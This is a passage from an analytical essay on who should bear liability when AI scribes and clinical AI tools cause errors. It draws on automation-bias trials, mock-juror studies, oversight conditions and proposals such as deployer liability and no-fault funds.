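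The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to a system takes the blame when it fails, even though she barely controls it, and this protects the technology and its makers. In two of Elish's examples, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, much of the blame went to the operators and pilots.

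Contracts can produce the same result. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes a wrongful death case in Alabama about a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" fits some tasks better than others. A dispatcher who reads a live translation from a language she doesn't speak has almost no control over what the text says. A doctor who signs a short note minutes after the visit has much more control, so it is fair to blame her if she didn't read it.

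Doctors who do try to judge an AI can still misjudge it. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

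Neely concludes that the physicians didn't reliably override the AI. But they overrode it more often than not in the last round, when it was always wrong and every correct answer was therefore an override. When the AI was right 90% of the time, they did worse than it did, so they must have rejected some correct answers. They could override the AI but often did so when it was right. The trial was a laboratory task on one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

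The result also counts against a remedy from an earlier section, writing down one's own answer before seeing the AI's. In the final round, the group that did this was 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The remedy may still help with notes, since recalling what a patient said is a different skill from classifying a heart sound, but this trial makes that less likely.

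### A licence and insurance

One argument for blaming the doctor is that a medical board can suspend her if she is careless, and her insurer can pay a patient who would otherwise get nothing. But regulators and insurers could do much the same for companies. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, already has malpractice insurance, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants laws that require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. The argument therefore depends on who is insured today, which a legislature could change.

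Insurance also weakens the incentive that liability is supposed to create, because the insurer pays most of the cost of a claim. An insurer could restore some of that incentive by basing premiums on the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. This would be easier for a hospital than for a single doctor, who would need months to review enough planted errors for a reliable measurement.

### Whether blame makes people check

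There is some evidence that accountability reduces errors. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students work on a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors. The students weren't professionals, and unlike most doctors who sign a flawed note, they could expect to find out soon afterwards how they had done.

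Lijo's formula from the first section helps to show when blame would work. With the illustrative values given there, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, correcting it takes 10, and an error that gets through costs somebody 600. A reviewer who weighs all 600 minutes releases 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts with an error. If she weighs only 60 of them, checking isn't worth her time at all, and the full 4% go out flawed. Making her answerable could therefore remove almost four-fifths of the errors, but only if she can spend nearly eight minutes on each draft. If her schedule allows two, the share released with an error is

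4% × exp(−2/5) ≈ 2.7%,

however much she fears a lawsuit. Beyond that point, more blame changes nothing unless the hospital also gives her more time.

### What mock jurors punish

Blame can also change which mistakes a reviewer prefers to make. In Toro-Tobon's example, a specialist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting a wrong flag would give the patient an unnecessary biopsy, while overriding a correct one would delay treatment and might leave the specialist liable.

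Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how a jury might judge such a case in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). About 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The study randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the approximate share who sided with the patient.

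| What the AI found | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| It flagged the abnormality, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50% | 64% |
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI. When the AI had also missed the abnormality, they were not clearly more lenient than when no AI was used. In the brain-bleed case, participants were much more lenient if they also learned how often the AI's flags were wrong, so a hospital that measures false alarms may protect its doctors as well as its patients.

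In an experiment reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose before a patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor more favourably if he accepted advice to give standard care, but rejecting advice to give unusual care did not similarly improve their view of him.

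To see how this pushes a reviewer towards agreement, let q be the probability that the AI is right, Lₒ her expected liability if she overrides an AI that is right, and Lₐ her expected liability if she accepts one that is wrong. If she cares only about her own liability, she should override when

q < Lₐ / (Lₐ + Lₒ).

Suppose a doctor is trying to minimize her liability. If she is equally liable for overriding a correct AI and for following a wrong one, she overrides whenever the AI is more likely wrong than right. If her liability for overriding a correct AI is four times as large, she overrides only when the AI has less than a 20% chance of being right. Some of this caution is proper, since missing a cancer is worse than doing a needless biopsy. The caution harms patients when the doctor's liability is more lopsided than the medical risks.

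The juror studies measure only part of this. Bernstein's participants never judged a radiologist who had accepted a false flag, so the results don't give the ratio of the two liabilities. Participants also read short descriptions and decided alone, while real jurors hear experts and deliberate. Most claims settle before a jury sees them.

A doctor who rejects a false sentence in a scribe's note can point to the transcript, if it still exists. A doctor who dismisses a warning from checking software is closer to the radiologist's position. CARE, the flagging tool described earlier, raised about 20 wrong omission flags for every four or five right ones. If software logs each dismissal, a lawyer can later find the one correct flag the doctor dismissed and leave out the 20 wrong ones. The doctor could protect herself by accepting every flag, but that would fill notes with trivia and make them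 harder for the next doctor to use. A deployer should keep a record of the false-alarm rate with the log.

Jurors may also blame a reviewer less for following a routine that doesn't catch more errors. In a later experiment by Bernstein's group, about three-quarters of participants blamed a radiologist who had read a scan once, with the AI's finding already visible, but only about half blamed one who had read it both before and after seeing the finding. In the heart-sound trial, forming a view first didn't improve accuracy.

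### What a deployer would have to provide

Davy van de Sande and colleagues, in an npj Digital Medicine commentary, name four conditions that make human judgement an effective safeguard. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises them, they are knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. The commentary covers medical AI in general. For an AI scribe, the conditions might come to this:

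| Condition | What the deployer would have to provide |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training on the scribe's usual errors, the transcript beside the draft, and a notice when an update changes the software |
| Time | Minutes for checking in the appointment schedule, based on how long a careful check takes |
| Authority | Freedom to reject a draft or stop using the scribe without a penalty, and a named person who can suspend it for everyone |
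| Ability to intervene | A way to write the note by hand, to correct a note already filed, and to alert staff who have read it |

Checking time is the most expensive item to provide and the easiest to take back. The study of 8,581 clinicians found savings of 13 minutes per eight scheduled hours, which is only 39 seconds a note for a doctor who signs 20 notes in that time. If the hospital fills those minutes with another appointment, none are left for checking. Some of the Reddit contributors Atiku and colleagues studied expected this to happen. The researchers advise hospitals to measure how much checking work remains before counting any time as saved.

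Atiku and colleagues also distinguish authority over one text from authority over the system. A doctor who deletes an invented examination from a note has protected one patient. If the AI scribe invents one every week, she needs someone who will act on her report, or her colleagues will keep signing notes with the same error. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists what an institution should put in writing for each review: who does it, when they do it, what information they have, what power they have to reverse a decision, and how they record the review.

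Meeting all of Van de Sande's conditions wouldn't guarantee a good check. Qazi's physicians had training, time and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT, yet planted errors lowered their scores. The conditions are better read as the minimum a deployer must provide before it may fairly blame a reviewer. The deployer has to test the review to learn whether it works. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how people respond when the software gives wrong advice and when it withholds advice.

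Price doubts that hospitals can meet such conditions widely. Doctors are often bad at catching AI errors, and many places have no suitable doctor at all. He told Michigan Law that if a tool can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check each answer, it has lost its value for patients who can't reach one. Where people do review AI output, he wants hospitals to define the reviewers' task narrowly. In the longer term, he wants developers to test systems for use with little supervision and experts to audit random samples.

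### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla go further in JAMA. They argue that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors alone at a task, requiring a doctor to correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they were tested on. In a 2023 trial, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those receiving standard care.

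Their main support is the meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024). The overall averages given in an earlier section don't show that the results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Combining the two improved on both when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The JAMA essay offers two explanations: experts tend to distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithms are more accurate, and doctors who rely on AI may lose skill.

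In Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science*, its AI system, MAI-DxO, was much more accurate than generalist physicians at diagnosing simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. In an earlier comparison, where physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet, MAI-DxO was right about four times as often as they were. With references, the ratio on the hard cases is a little over two to one.

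These results are a serious objection to having a generalist correct the diagnosis in an AI's advice. She may well replace right answers with wrong ones, and holding her liable for overriding the AI wouldn't help her tell them apart. The JAMA paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that AI still fails unpredictably on some adversarial tests. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, so two of the paper's four authors stand to gain if hospitals drop the requirement.

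The results don't settle who should check a note against its source. Diagnosis draws on medical knowledge, and the model has more of that than any doctor. Checking a note depends on facts about one visit, such as whether the patient said "penicillin" or whether anyone examined the rash. Even a model that can solve very hard cases has no access to what the microphone missed. By the logic of the meta-analysis, adding a person should help when she knows more than the model. The fair test would compare errors in unreviewed drafts with errors in the signed versions, including errors that reviewers introduced.

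An AI-drafted reply to a patient contains both kinds of statement. A sensible deployer might ask the doctor to confirm the facts about the patient and send medical disagreements to a specialist or a second system, instead of expecting her to overrule the model alone. This is close to Price's narrowly defined task and would clarify what the doctor is responsible for.

### Ways to divide the liability

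| Who pays the patient | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer | One named person answers for each text | She can't change the software or her schedule |
| The reviewer and the deployer | The organisation that sets the schedule shares the cost | Each can blame the other while the patient waits |
| The developer | One repair can protect patients in every clinic | It doesn't control how carefully people review |
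| A no-fault fund | The patient needn't prove negligence | It gives nobody a reason to prevent errors unless payments into it depend on safety |

Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that in most US states, healthcare providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. He describes a standoff between hospitals and the leading AI companies over who will be liable for more independent systems, and says Utah is considering shared liability.

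The AMA's October 2026 framework would give physicians, developers and health systems separate responsibilities, and it targets contract clauses through which vendors pass their losses on to customers (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI tool they used as intended injures a patient. It would make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harm from tools they require doctors to use.

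The AMA represents the doctors its proposed shield would protect. Hospitals want developers to monitor the software, and the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring duties that exceed a product's risk. The AMA's shield also has a large gap, because it covers doctors only when they use the software as intended, and developers write the instructions. If an AI scribe's intended use includes checking every note, a doctor who skimmed one would not be covered.

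Its underlying principle, that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to understand a risk and prevent harm, is more useful. A doctor who heard "wrist brace" is best placed to remove "thumb spica" from the note. The developer is best placed to act if an AI scribe keeps inventing examinations, and the hospital is if it allows only one minute per note. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides the duties similarly, with developers documenting limits and validating updates, hospitals testing and monitoring locally, and clinicians interpreting the output for their patient.

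An injured patient can't be expected to work out which of these failures hurt him. The best way to share liability would probably be to make the deployer pay him first and then recover money from the developer, or from a doctor who was reckless. The deployer is the easiest for him to find, and it chose the software, set the schedule and decided how long to keep the recordings. Abulibdeh and colleagues also want institutional liability, but would place it on the organisations that design the tools as well as those that deploy them.

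No-fault compensation would spare the patient most of the argument over blame. New Zealand's public accident scheme pays for injuries caused by treatment without requiring proof of negligence, and patients there generally give up the right to sue for compensation. Under such a scheme, the man who reacted to amoxicillin would have to show that the drug injured him, but not what he had said about penicillin, so a deleted recording would matter much less. Somebody would still have to find out why the note was wrong. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) therefore sets out a framework that pairs redress for patients with an investigation of each incident.

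A levy on each draft could pay for the fund and reward safer deployers. Suppose that, as in the first section, 16 of every 1,000 drafts go out flawed, that one flawed draft in 1,000 injures someone, and that an injury costs $100,000. The levy would be

0.016 × 0.001 × $100,000 = $1.60 a draft.

A hospital whose reviewers catch 20% of flawed drafts instead of 60% would release twice as many flawed drafts and pay a levy of $3.20 instead of $1.60. A doctor who earns $150 an hour costs $2.50 a minute, so the $1.60 difference wouldn't pay for one more minute of checking. A hospital that looked only at the levy would accept the lower catch rate, so regulators would still have to set a minimum.
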